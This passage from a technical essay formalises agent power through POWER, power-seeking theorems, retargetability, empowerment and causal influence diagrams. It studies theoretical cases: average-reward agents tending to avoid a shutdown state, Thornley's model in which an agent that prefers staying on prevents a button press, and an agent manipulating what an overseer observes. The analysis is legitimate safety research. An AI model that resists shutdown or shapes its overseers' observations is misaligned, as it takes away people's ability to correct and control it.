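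An agent's POWER also changes little when it takes a step it can immediately undo. Turner and colleagues show that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. When γ is 0.99, such a step changes the agent's POWER by no more than 0.01. Large changes come from steps it can't quickly undo, such as going through one of the doors.

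### POWER and unavoidable events

The 3/4 in the right-hand room is a case of a general formula. Suppose an agent can go to any of *n* final states at the next step. The chance that all *n* rewards are below some number *x* is *x* to the power *n*, so the chance that the highest is above *x* is 1 − *xⁿ*. For a quantity between 0 and 1, adding up this chance over all values of *x* gives its average:

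∫₀¹ (1 − *xⁿ*) d*x* = 1 − 1/(*n* + 1) = *n*/(*n* + 1)

In such a case, the smallest event the agent cannot prevent contains all *n* final states, as in the right-hand room. So if this event has size *n*, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1). Going from one option to two adds 1/6 to POWER, but going from 99 to 100 adds only about 0.0001. With 99 options the agent can already expect a reward of 0.99, so few goals benefit much from another option.

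This link between POWER and unavoidable events does not hold when chance affects the outcome. The table compares the formula with the actual POWER in six cases from earlier sections, with uniform rewards. In the last four, only the final outcome's reward counts. Rain and sun are equally likely in the umbrella cases.

| Position | Size of smallest unavoidable event (*n*) | *n*/(*n* + 1) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
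| left-hand room | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| right-hand room | 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| remove one of four outcomes | 2 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| raise one of four outcomes to 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| umbrella, weather unseen | 2 | 2/3 | 37/60 |
| umbrella, weather seen | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent that can remove an outcome and the agent that can raise an outcome's probability have the same POWER, although the first can prevent any single outcome and the second can prevent none. The two umbrella agents' smallest unavoidable events are the same size, but the agent that sees the weather has more POWER because it can pick the better outcome in rain and the better outcome in sun, while the other has to make one choice for both.

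### Changing the rewards

A different distribution of rewards can reverse a POWER ranking. If A's reward is always between 0.8 and 1, while every other state's reward is still uniform between 0 and 1, the left-hand room has a POWER of 0.9 and the right-hand room still has 0.75. Turner and colleagues note that if a distribution puts all the reward on one inescapable state, that state has the highest possible POWER.

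In this example the ranking changes because we favoured a particular state, but it can also change when we treat all states alike. Suppose each of the four outcomes in the remove-or-raise example is independently either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0).

| Chance that an outcome is good | POWER of removing an outcome | POWER of raising an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

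Removing an outcome is better when most outcomes are good, and raising one is better when most are bad, as with the agents that were easy or hard to please. The two abilities have equal POWER under uniform rewards only because high and low rewards are then equally common.

### Which goals are "most" goals

Besides measuring POWER, Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most goals. In the exits example with uniform rewards, going right is optimal for three quarters of goals if the agent cares only about its final state, because three of the four final states are on the right. If the agent discounts the future, the rewards of the two rooms also matter, and the share falls to 74.9% when γ is 0.9 and 67.5% when γ is 0.5. It approaches one half as γ approaches 0.

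For an agent that cares only about its final state, this share equals the POWER of the right-hand room. If the best reward on the right is *x*, the chance that A's reward is lower is also *x*. Averaging the best reward over goals gives the POWER, and averaging the chance gives the share, so the two are equal. The equality depends on the left-hand room having a single option. If it had two, the left-hand room would have a POWER of 2/3 and the right-hand room 3/4, but going right would be optimal for 3/5 of goals.

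An early version of Turner and colleagues' theory assumed independent rewards with the same distribution in every state. The published version drops this assumption and instead counts goals within an orbit, which is the set of reward functions produced by rearranging one function's rewards among the states in every possible way. For example, a reward function that gives three states rewards of 10, 5 and 0 has an orbit of six reward functions, because there are six ways to assign those numbers to three states.

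An action is then optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another, if every orbit contains at least as many reward functions for which only the first action is optimal as reward functions for which only the second is. Ties don't count for either action. For average-reward agents in the exits example, if the seven states all have different rewards, the orbit contains 5,040 reward functions. Going left is optimal for the 1,260 that give A the highest reward among the final states, and going right is optimal for the other 3,780.

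The same method works for probability distributions over reward functions. In the distribution above, A's reward is always between 0.8 and 1. The orbit of this distribution contains seven distributions, one for each state that could have this reward range. The left-hand room has more POWER under one of them, and the right-hand room has more under the other six.

This is a stronger claim than that going right is optimal for more than half of all reward functions, because it rules out exceptions that fill entire orbits. A later post on TurnTrout compares the result to Minesweeper, a game in which some tiles of a board hide mines. If all we know is that at least half of the tiles hide mines, the mines could all be on the right. But if, for every tile, either that tile or its reflection across the board's diagonal hides a mine, some mines must be on the left, because some tiles on the left have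 their reflections there too. Turner no longer endorses that post's speculation about AI, but still considers its technical explanations correct.

The count gives every member of an orbit the same weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some of these reward functions than others. An orbit reassigns rewards among states but never changes how many rewards are high or low. When rewards are independent and have the same distribution in every state, permuting them doesn't change their joint distribution, so the orbit has only one member. We therefore can't use orbits to determine whether removing an outcome or raising one gives more power, because that depends on how many outcomes are good.

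### Copies and discounted rewards

Turner and colleagues look for a symmetry in the environment to prove that an action is optimal for most reward functions without checking each one. They describe each policy by the discounted time the agent spends in each state. They then check whether the descriptions for one action contain a copy of those for another, made by swapping pairs of states as in the previous section.

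In the exits example, we can swap the left-hand room with the right-hand room and A with B. The only plan on the left is to go through the left-hand room and stay in A. After the swap, it becomes the plan of going through the right-hand room and staying in B, which is one of the three plans on the right. So the right contains a copy of the left. The argument from here has three steps:

1. Take any reward function for which going left is the only optimal choice. The plan ending in A is then worth more than every plan on the right, including the one ending in B.
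2. Swap the rewards in the same way. The plan ending in B is now worth what the plan ending in A was worth before, and the other way round. Going right is therefore the only optimal choice.
3. Two different reward functions can't become the same one through this swap, since repeating the swap restores the originals. So every orbit has at least as many reward functions that lead right as lead left.

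The result favors going right because of the spare exits, C and D. If C has by far the highest reward, going right is optimal both before and after the swap. Going right is therefore optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left in every orbit, and for more in some orbits.

This argument holds at every discount rate, because the two plans being swapped have the same timing. A similar argument shows that the right-hand room has at least as much POWER as the left-hand room for most distributions. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner gave the everyday example of someone who needs to go to the grocery store. The person can phone a friend and ask for a lift, or phone and say "I hate you, get out of my life". Everything the person can do after the second call has a counterpart after the first, but only the first leaves the option of the lift.

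Few environments have such exact copies. If the left door opened directly onto A, the agent could reach A one step sooner than B, C or D. No swap could then turn the plan of going to A into a plan that uses the right door, so the result for discounted rewards would no longer apply, even though the right door would still lead to three final states and the left door to only one.

### Average reward and shutdown

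We can avoid the problem of timing by considering agents that maximise their average reward per step over an infinite future, which Turner and colleagues treat as the case where γ is 1. A finite delay doesn't change this average, which depends only on the agent's long-run behaviour. The agent may eventually stay in a single state, repeat a cycle of states forever, or, if chance is involved, visit certain states with fixed long-run frequencies.

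For these agents, we only need to compare the long-run possibilities. If one set of them contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with the agent's other useful long-run possibilities, then for most reward functions the larger set contains an optimal possibility. The path to A doesn't affect the average reward over time, so swapping A with B is enough, even if the left door doesn't open directly onto A.

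The theorem has a consequence for any state in which the agent could stay forever. If there is at least one other such state, then for most reward functions the agent can do at least as well by ending up somewhere other than the first. If there are at least two others, it is not also true that staying in the first is at least as good for most reward functions. This applies equally to a shutdown state and to a spot on the floor where a robot could stand idle. The robot can pass through that spot on its way elsewhere, but if an agent can't leave the shutdown state, it can end up elsewhere only by never entering it. Average-reward agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown in these models. If the agent could leave the shutdown state, for instance by being restarted, the theorem would show only that it tends not to stay there forever.

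An example on TurnTrout has 11 states, and the agent can stay in any of them as long as it likes. One state has no exit and represents shutdown. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, shutdown has a 1 in 11 chance of having the highest reward, so a sufficiently patient agent avoids it for 10 out of 11 goals.

The original theorem guarantees only that at least half of the reward functions in an orbit make it optimal to avoid such a state. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthen this guarantee in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. If the agent could rest in *n* other states, then for every reward function in an orbit that favours ending up in the given state, at least *n* favour ending up outside it. In the exits example, the guarantee rises from one half to the correct value of three quarters. In the video game Pac-Man, where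 the player dies on touching a ghost, dying immediately may be optimal for only one reward function in a million.

These numbers depend on what we count as a state. The Pac-Man result assumes that the screen at the end of a game shows the final position, so that different games end in different states. In the AXRP interview, Turner said that if every game ended with the same "game over" screen, average-reward agents would not necessarily tend to stay alive. Every game would end in the same state forever, so the average reward would be the same however long the agent survived. Turner suggested considering agents with γ slightly below 1 instead, because they still give weight to rewards from earlier in the game.

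Turner and colleagues show that POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1. So if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another when γ is 1, it also does when γ is close enough to 1. They leave open whether the actions that are optimal for most goals when γ is 1 are also optimal for most goals when γ is close to 1.

### Seeking POWER can be a detour

An action can lead to more POWER without being optimal for most goals. Suppose an agent at a junction can go to X or to Y. From X it can move to Y, and from Y to Z, but it can never go back. It can stay in any of the three for any length of time.

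| First move | Places where the agent can end up | POWER as γ approaches 1 | Share of goals for which the move is optimal, with γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X, Y or Z | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Y | Y or Z | 2/3 | 2/3 |

X has more POWER because the agent can still reach everything from there. But if Y or Z gives the most reward, going through X wastes a step, so a patient agent goes to X only if X gives the most reward. The values match those in an example Turner and colleagues use to show that their theorems are not true by definition. An agent that maximises average reward loses nothing from the wasted step, so going to X is optimal for it whatever its goal.

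Another reason for the difference is that POWER measures how much each goal benefits, while the share of goals counts each goal once. In Turner's example on AXRP, a person has a device that can teleport them to every place on Earth except one, and they could spend a moment upgrading it to reach that place too. The upgrade increases the person's power slightly, but for nearly every destination it is better to leave at once.

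TurnTrout gives an example where the distribution of rewards also matters. An agent can go up to a state where it stays forever, or go right along a path that later splits in two. Rewards are drawn independently, and high rewards are more likely than low ones. The value of going right combines several rewards, so it is less likely to be extremely high than the value of a single state. Going right leads to more POWER, but going up is optimal for more goals when γ is 0.12. The post gives the share of goals for which going up is optimal as about 91%, but its formula gives about 51%.

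The two properties do coincide at a fork where the agent must choose between two separate sets of places to end up. If one set contains a copy of the other, going towards the larger set seeks more POWER and, when optimality is judged by average reward, is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be common where actions are irreversible. The doors in the exits example form such a fork, but the junction above does not, because the agent can reach Y and Z either way.

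### What an agent knows how to do

POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for any goal, which can give strange results. One of your available policies picks the winning ticket in next week's lottery, but nobody would say that you have the power to win. As with the robber and the vault code, a successful strategy exists but the agent can't identify it.

Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the policy the agent would follow if it had that goal. In their example, one room leads to two final states that are easy to find. Another leads to three, but two of those are each reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, the first room has a POWER of 2/3 and the second 3/4. For an agent that hasn't discovered the two rare actions, the second room offers only one final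 state and its POWER falls to 1/2, so the agent has more power in the first room. The agent can also gain power without moving, by learning what its actions do.

### Agents that do not optimise

Real agents rarely follow optimal policies, but Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument doesn't depend on optimality. It requires only that changing some parameter, such as the agent's utility function, can redirect the agent's choice. They illustrate this with a Pac-Man agent that faces three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating an apple and eating a cherry. The agent must stay alive to get either fruit.

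Suppose the agent picks the outcome with the highest utility, and its utilities are 10 for the ghost, 5 for the apple and 0 for the cherry. It chooses the ghost and dies. If we swap the utilities of the ghost and the apple, it chooses the apple, and if we instead swap those of the ghost and the cherry, it chooses the cherry. The same two swaps work if the apple is worth 0 and the cherry 5. Two of the six utility functions in the orbit therefore lead to the ghost, and the swaps turn each of them into two others that lead to a fruit.

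The table shows how four kinds of agent choose. A maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility, and a minimiser picks the one with the lowest. A Boltzmann agent picks each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

| Utilities of ghost, apple, cherry | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann agent's chance of the ghost | Satisficer's chance of the ghost |
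|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | ghost | cherry | 0.993 | 1/2 |
| 10, 0, 5 | ghost | apple | 0.993 | 1/2 |
| 5, 10, 0 | apple | cherry | 0.007 | 1/2 |
| 5, 0, 10 | cherry | apple | 0.007 | 1/2 |
| 0, 10, 5 | apple | ghost | below 0.001 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 10 | cherry | ghost | below 0.001 | 0 |

For each of the first three agents, four of the utility functions make a fruit more likely than the ghost and two do the opposite. Even an agent that gets as little utility as possible usually stays alive. For the satisficer, two utility functions make a fruit more likely, none makes the ghost more likely, and four make the two outcomes equally likely.

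The general condition concerns two sets of outcomes, *A* (here, the ghost) and *B* (the two fruits), and a set of permitted parameter settings. A setting favours *B* if it makes the agent more likely to choose an outcome in *B* than one in *A*. In the simplest case, every permutation of a permitted setting is also permitted. The agent's decision rule is then simply retargetable from *A* to *B* if a single permutation turns every setting that favours *A* into one that favours *B*. If so, every orbit contains at least as many settings that favour *B* as favour *A*.

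A stronger condition leads to a stronger result. The decision rule is *n*-retargetable from *A* to *B* if, for every orbit, we can choose *n* permutations that meet three requirements:

1. Each of them turns every permitted setting in the orbit that favours *A* into one that favours *B*.
2. The new settings are also permitted.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same new setting, even if they start from different settings that favour *A*.

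Each setting that favours *A* then yields *n* settings that favour *B*, and the third requirement ensures that we don't count any of these twice. Every orbit therefore contains at least *n* times as many permitted settings that favour *B* as favour *A*. In the Pac-Man example, the maximiser is 2-retargetable from the ghost to the fruits.

The parameter doesn't have to be a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli describe an agent with a setting from 1 to 6 that chooses the ghost when the setting is 1 and a fruit otherwise. Swapping 1 for any of the other five numbers redirects the agent from the ghost to a fruit. An agent that chooses the ghost regardless of its setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

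We can check the condition by looking only at the options for a large class of agents, including every agent whose probability of choosing an option depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. If *B* contains *n* copies of *A*, then in each orbit, at least *n* times as many utility functions lead such an agent to favour *B* as lead it to favour *A*. Each copy must come from swapping pairs of outcomes, and the swap must leave the whole menu of options and the other copies unchanged.

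### Actions, outcomes and competence

Whether a retargetable agent tends to keep its options open depends on what a change of parameter redirects. Turner and Tadepalli use the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player starts on a platform and has five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose an agent gets a reward for the action itself and picks the action with the highest reward. At least four times as many reward functions favour the other actions as favour going down. This is still true if the agent will die unless it goes down, so it tends to die. An agent rewarded for what happens later would tend to go down in that case, because most of the outcomes it could reach require it to survive.

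The agent also has to be capable enough for a change of reward to affect where it goes. The first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* contains a key, and other rooms contain items such as swords. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents trained with rewards for the items they hold at the end. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, never reached the key in published experiments. It therefore never received any reward, and changing the value of a sword could not affect what it learned. It stays in the first room under every such reward function, so it is not retargetable away from that room.

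By contrast, an algorithm that can explore the first few rooms learns to stay in the first room and take the key only if the key is worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values then makes it learn to leave and fetch the sword. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for an ideal agent that can reach every item and gets a positive reward for each, at least three times as many reward functions favour leaving the first room as favour staying.

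They exclude the reward function that gives every item a value of zero, because permuting zeros changes nothing. If an agent stays in the first room when it gets no reward, no permutation can redirect it. Their proofs cover agents that follow precisely defined rules, including a simple learning algorithm that tries single actions and remembers the rewards. They speculate that more capable learning algorithms are generally more retargetable, citing the contrast between DQN and algorithms that explore better.

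## Power as influence: information flow and causal graphs

To calculate POWER, we have to decide how likely each goal is. Empowerment avoids that decision by leaving goals out. It measures, in bits, how much difference an agent's actions can make to what happens later. Causal influence diagrams include the agent's goal again, so we can use them to determine whether the agent would gain anything by influencing a particular variable.

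### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, start from the board game Othello, where a player with more available moves is usually better off. Counting moves gives a rough measure of influence, but the measure is inaccurate when two moves have the same result or one move can have several. They therefore treat the agent's actions as a message and what the agent later senses of the world as the received signal. The more one can learn about the message from the signal, the more influence the actions have.

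Uncertainty in this setting is measurable in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and in general the uncertainty H is the average of log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability of whatever happens. The mutual information between an action A and a later state S is the amount by which learning the action reduces our uncertainty about the state:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish causes from effects. If it rains half the time and an agent carries an umbrella exactly when it rains, the umbrella and the weather share one bit of information, but carrying the umbrella doesn't cause the rain. Empowerment avoids this problem by using channel capacity, which is the highest mutual information between actions and outcomes that the agent could produce by choosing its actions at random, with any probabilities. If the agent decides at random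 whether to carry the umbrella, its choice shares no information with the weather, whatever the probabilities, so its empowerment over the weather is zero.

The *n*-step empowerment of a state is the channel capacity from sequences of *n* actions to the state *n* steps later. If transitions are deterministic, the actions determine the resulting state, so H(S | A) is zero. The capacity is therefore the maximum of H(S), which is log₂ *k* when the agent reaches each of the *k* reachable states equally often. In the exits example, the left-hand room has an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and the right-hand room has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

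The hall has one bit of empowerment over one step and two bits over two steps, so whether it ranks above or below the right-hand room depends on the horizon. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary and takes no account of the agent's discount rate. They also note that empowerment can miss control over the path to the final state. Suppose one agent chooses between two states once and stays in the one it chose, while another chooses again at every step. Both have one bit of empowerment at every horizon, although over ten steps the first agent has two possible histories and the second has 1,024. Measuring capacity over whole histories would fix this, giving the first agent one bit and the second ten.

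Empowerment concerns what an agent could do. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this potential empowerment and distinguishes it from effective empowerment, which is the information that a particular way of behaving carries. A hiker on a peak has potential empowerment because there are many trails to choose from, and has effective empowerment only if they take different trails on different occasions. An agent that always leaves the right-hand room for C has a potential empowerment of 1.58 bits but an effective empowerment of zero, since we already know it will arrive in C.

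In *Empowerment – An Introduction*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) propose potential empowerment as a motive for agents without a specific task. Empowerment is meant to capture the kind of preparedness that makes most people prefer to own a corkscrew even when they have no bottle to open. On this view, losing all empowerment amounts to death, so an agent that seeks empowerment will also try to stay alive.

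### A noisy switch

Suppose a switch has two settings, "up" for light and "down" for dark, and each setting produces the opposite result 11% of the time. If we count chance as part of the environment, the matrix looks like this:

| | Switch works (89%) | Switch misfires (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | light | dark |
| **Down** | dark | light |

This is matching pennies with chance as the second player. Both rows contain both "light" and "dark", so both results are unavoidable, meaning the agent can't rule either out, and it controls neither.

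But the agent has some influence. If it chooses each setting half the time, the room is light half the time, so H(S) is one bit. Once we know the setting, the remaining uncertainty is 0.11 × log₂(1/0.11) + 0.89 × log₂(1/0.89), which is about 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50. The difference is about half a bit, and no other mix of settings makes it larger, so the agent's empowerment is about half a bit. By setting the switch many thousands of times and using an error-correcting code, the agent could send a message at a rate of almost one bit for every two settings, with very little risk of error.

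| Chance of the opposite result | Does the agent control the light? | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 1 |
| 0.01 | no | 0.92 |
| 0.11 | no | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | no | 0 |
| 0.89 | no | 0.50 |
| 1 | yes | 1 |

The four middle rows have the same unavoidable events, but empowerment ranges from 0.92 bits to zero. So when chance affects the outcome, what an agent cannot prevent doesn't determine how much influence it has.

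If an agent controls an event and can sense whether it happens, the agent has at least one bit of empowerment. It can choose between a strategy that ensures the event and one that prevents it, and whether the event happens always reveals which strategy it used. An agent with less than one bit therefore controls no event it can sense. However, an agent can have more than one bit and still control no event. For example, an agent that can pick any of 100 outcomes, but faces a one-in-a-million chance that a meteor strikes first, has over six bits of empowerment and controls no event.

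The next table adds empowerment to the comparison of positions from earlier sections. As before, rain and sun are equally likely, and POWER assumes uniform rewards for the final outcomes.

| Position | Size of smallest unavoidable event | POWER | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| left-hand room | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| right-hand room | 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| remove one of four outcomes | 2 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
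| raise one of four outcomes to 1/2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| umbrella, weather unseen | 2 | 0.62 | 1 |
| umbrella, weather seen | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| noisy switch | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Being able to remove an outcome gives an agent twice as much empowerment as being able to raise one, although the two abilities give equal POWER. Seeing the weather makes an umbrella more useful to the agent but doesn't increase its empowerment. If we find the agent in the rain with an umbrella, we learn only its strategy for rain, so we learn one bit from the outcome whether or not it saw the weather.

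In other cases, empowerment depends on what the agent knows. The robber who doesn't know the vault's code has no empowerment over the vault if both digits are equally likely to open it. Learning the code gives him one bit of empowerment.

### Empowerment and lotteries

Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment measures the size of the set of probability distributions an agent can produce over later states. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one distribution is from another. The central distribution is the one whose distance to the farthest distribution the agent can produce is as small as possible, and that distance is the empowerment. For the noisy switch, the central distribution is 50/50, and the distributions produced by "up" and "down" are each half a bit from it, so the empowerment is half a bit.

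This connects empowerment to Tarsney's account of power as a range of lotteries. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, it has at least as much empowerment, though not necessarily more, as the umbrella example shows. Because empowerment is a single number, it also ranks two positions when neither offers every lottery the other does. By Tarsney's Proposition 5, it therefore cannot always predict which position a random agent would choose.

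Ji and colleagues do find a guarantee in the other direction. They consider an agent that learns a set of skills, then receives a random reward function and picks the best skill for it. If there are finitely many states and the reward distribution is symmetric across them, the agent's average reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information its skills carry.

Despite this lower bound, a position with more empowerment can be worse for the average goal. Suppose one agent can choose between two outcomes with certainty. Another can aim at any of three outcomes but hits its target only 80% of the time, and otherwise gets one of the other two at random. The first agent has one bit of empowerment and the second only 0.66. But with uniform rewards, the second agent has slightly more POWER, 0.675 against 0.667, because having a third option adds more value for the average goal than the lower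 reliability takes away. Ji and colleagues give a similar example.

### Differences nobody cares about

Empowerment counts every difference that an agent can make and sense, however trivial, and Klyubin and colleagues accept this. If an animal that lives in darkness can produce a flash that it can see, that ability adds to its empowerment even if the flash is useless.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case where this turns out badly. A robot decides which of a person's controls will work, but it doesn't know which of four possible goals the person has.

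- The robot can activate a board of seven toggles that have nothing to do with any of the goals. At each of three steps, the person can flip one toggle or none. This allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits.
- The robot can instead freeze the toggles and activate the controls that achieve the goals. The person can then achieve any one of the four at any of the three steps, or do nothing. This allows 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits.

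A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would activate the toggles, and the person could then achieve nothing they wanted. Proposals to have AI systems protect human power could fail in the same way if they measure that power by empowerment.

One response is to count only some of the differences. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a sensor picks out the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control, and empowerment ignores the rest. This restriction can lower empowerment but never raise it. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that, in a deterministic environment, empowerment over observations equals empowerment over states only if the agent can tell the relevant states apart. For example, if B and C look the same, empowerment in the right-hand room is one bit instead of 1.58. But someone then has to decide which differences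 matter, and empowerment was attractive because it seemed to avoid that decision.

Differences too small to matter are also hard to exclude. Ji and colleagues show that when states form a continuum, an agent can have any number of distinguishable skills that all lead to almost the same state. Its empowerment can then grow without limit, even though every skill works about equally well for any goal whose rewards vary smoothly across states.

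Even influence over the right things can be useless. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a device with which a person achieves either of two goals 90% of the time and otherwise gets a failure that looks the same for both. An observer who watches the result learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal. If someone swaps the wiring and the person keeps using the device as before, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. Similarly, the noisy switch has an empowerment of half a bit whether it misfires 11% or 89% of the time, but someone who doesn't know which rate applies can't tell which setting is more likely to produce the result they want.

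We can infer empowerment from success, though. If a person reliably achieves whichever of several incompatible goals they have, we can tell the goal from the result, so their actions must have carried that information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this reasoning to derive a lower bound on empowerment. For someone who wants "light" or "dark" with equal probability and gets it 89% of the time, the bound is half a bit, which is all the empowerment the noisy switch provides.

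They also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each, where every outcome was a possible goal and the wiring was not swapped. In just 57.8% of the environments, the state with the most empowerment was also the state where the result revealed the most about the goal. So the measures often disagree even in environments that weren't designed to separate them.

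### Influence in both directions

The environment also influences the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as its susceptibility to what it observes, measured by the information that flows from its observations to its actions. Since the agent's actions are the environment's inputs, the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity, and the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. In a two-player poker game, for example, each player's influence on the other equals the other's responsiveness. An agent therefore has no empowerment in an environment that doesn't respond to its actions, however capable the agent is.

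Abel and colleagues prove that a given agent's plasticity and empowerment limit each other. The information that the agent's actions and observations share is made up of its empowerment, which is the information flowing from actions to observations, and its plasticity, which is the information flowing from observations to actions. Over the same period, their sum cannot exceed the amount of information that the actions or the observations can hold, whichever is less.

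The paper illustrates the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss determines the light, so the mouse can learn the most from the light there. At the other end, the lever completely determines the light, so the mouse learns nothing new from it. In the rooms between, the lever affects the light but doesn't fully determine it. The limit applies only within a given period, so an agent can spend one period learning and another acting on what it has learned.

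### Causal influence diagrams

Empowerment doesn't depend on what an agent wants, so it doesn't identify which of its possible influences the agent has a reason to use. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) addresses this question with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to their direct effects, and some nodes represent the agent's decisions and its utility. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

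One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and receives a reward for clicks. The post affects clicks directly, and it also affects them by changing the user's opinions:

- post → clicks
- post → opinions → clicks

To find out whether the system has a reason to influence opinions, we separate these two effects. We imagine that the user sees the post the system chose but has the opinions a different post would have produced. If this would change the expected number of clicks, the system's influence on opinions affects its reward.

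In general, let *d* be a possible decision, let U be the agent's utility, and let U with the subscript X(*d*) be the utility if X responded to *d* while everything else responded to the agent's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some *d* makes these two expectations differ, given what the agent observes:

E[U_X(*d*)] ≠ E[U]

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to utility. If there is no such path, either the decision doesn't affect X or X doesn't affect utility. Giving X the value it would have had under a different decision then leaves utility unchanged, so there is no incentive. If there is a path, we can always choose parameters that create an incentive, but other parameters may not, so a path shows only that an incentive is possible.

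"Control" has a weaker meaning in "instrumental control incentive" than it has had so far. Suppose an agent with the noisy switch gets a utility of 1 if the room is light and 0 if it is dark. It chooses "up" and has an expected utility of 0.89, which would fall to 0.11 if the light responded as if the agent had chosen "down". The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the light, even though it can neither ensure nor prevent either result.

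### Being able to control a button and having a reason to

The shutdown button shows why we need to separate ability from incentive. Suppose that overriding is no longer possible, so a press always switches the agent off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which discusses a model by Elliott Thornley, the agent can press the button itself, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone, in which case someone presses it with a certain probability. The path is:

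action → button → on or off → utility

If an agent's attempts to press a shutdown button or prevent its being pressed always succeed, the agent controls whether the button is pressed, regardless of its preferences. How it uses that control depends on its preferences. Thornley proves, under six assumptions, that the agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and reliably presses the button if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

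| The agent's situation | Empowerment over the button | Incentive on the button | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| cannot affect the button, prefers to stay on | 0 bits | no | nothing |
| can press or prevent, prefers to stay on | 1 bit | yes | prevents |
| can press or prevent, prefers to be off | 1 bit | yes | presses |
| can press or prevent, values both equally | 1 bit | no | any of the three |

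In the top row, the agent would gain from controlling the button but can't affect it. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the button has value of control but there is no instrumental control incentive. In the bottom row, the agent has full control and no reason to use it. The last three rows have the same diagram, so we can't tell from the path whether the agent will press the button, keep it from being pressed, or not care.

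Designers can therefore remove an incentive by removing either the agent's influence or its reason to use it. For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Posts may still change the user's opinions, but these changes no longer affect the reward. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that works similarly. An ordinary learning agent has a control incentive on every later state that its action affects. Under MONA, the reward for an action depends only on its immediate result and an overseer's approval, so the agent has no incentive to use the action to control later states, though it may still be able to affect them.

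The absence of an incentive doesn't rule out harm, because an agent can change things it has no reason to change. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, introduces the separate concept of impact incentives, which covers side-effects as well as useful influence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to why an agent chose its policy, whereas an instrumental control incentive depends on whether influencing a variable would matter under optimal policies.

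### What a path leaves out

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that we can't use their graphical results to compare the strength of incentives. The noisy switch has the same diagram at every error rate. If light is worth *w* to the agent, the difference in expected utility between "up" and "down" is 0.98*w* when the switch misfires 1% of the time, 0.78*w* at 11%, and zero at 50%. The difference also grows with *w*, so an agent that values light highly but has a barely working switch can have the same incentive as one that values light less but has a reliable switch. To compare incentives, we need the probabilities and utilities as well as the graph.

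The path criterion also doesn't distinguish between kinds of influence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers an overseer who observes an agent's conduct and decides whether to veto it. A path runs from the agent's policy through its conduct, the overseer's observations and the veto decision to the outcome. An agent that earns trust by behaving well influences the overseer along this path, and so does one that manipulates what the overseer sees. The criterion therefore permits a control incentive on the overseer's observations in both cases. *The Veto Variable* distinguishes them by whether the agent affects the decision only through accurate observation of what it does. Under most welfare goals, the agent still has an incentive to influence what the overseer sees, unless the goal values accurate observation or an informed decision for its own sake.

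## Whether one agent's power is another's loss of control

Power is only partly rivalrous, although arguments about the dangers of power-seeking AI often assume that an agent can gain it only at the expense of others. Two agents can never both control the same event, but each can have a great deal of power as long as the other doesn't resist, and some gains in power don't reduce anyone else's control.

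### Opposite powers

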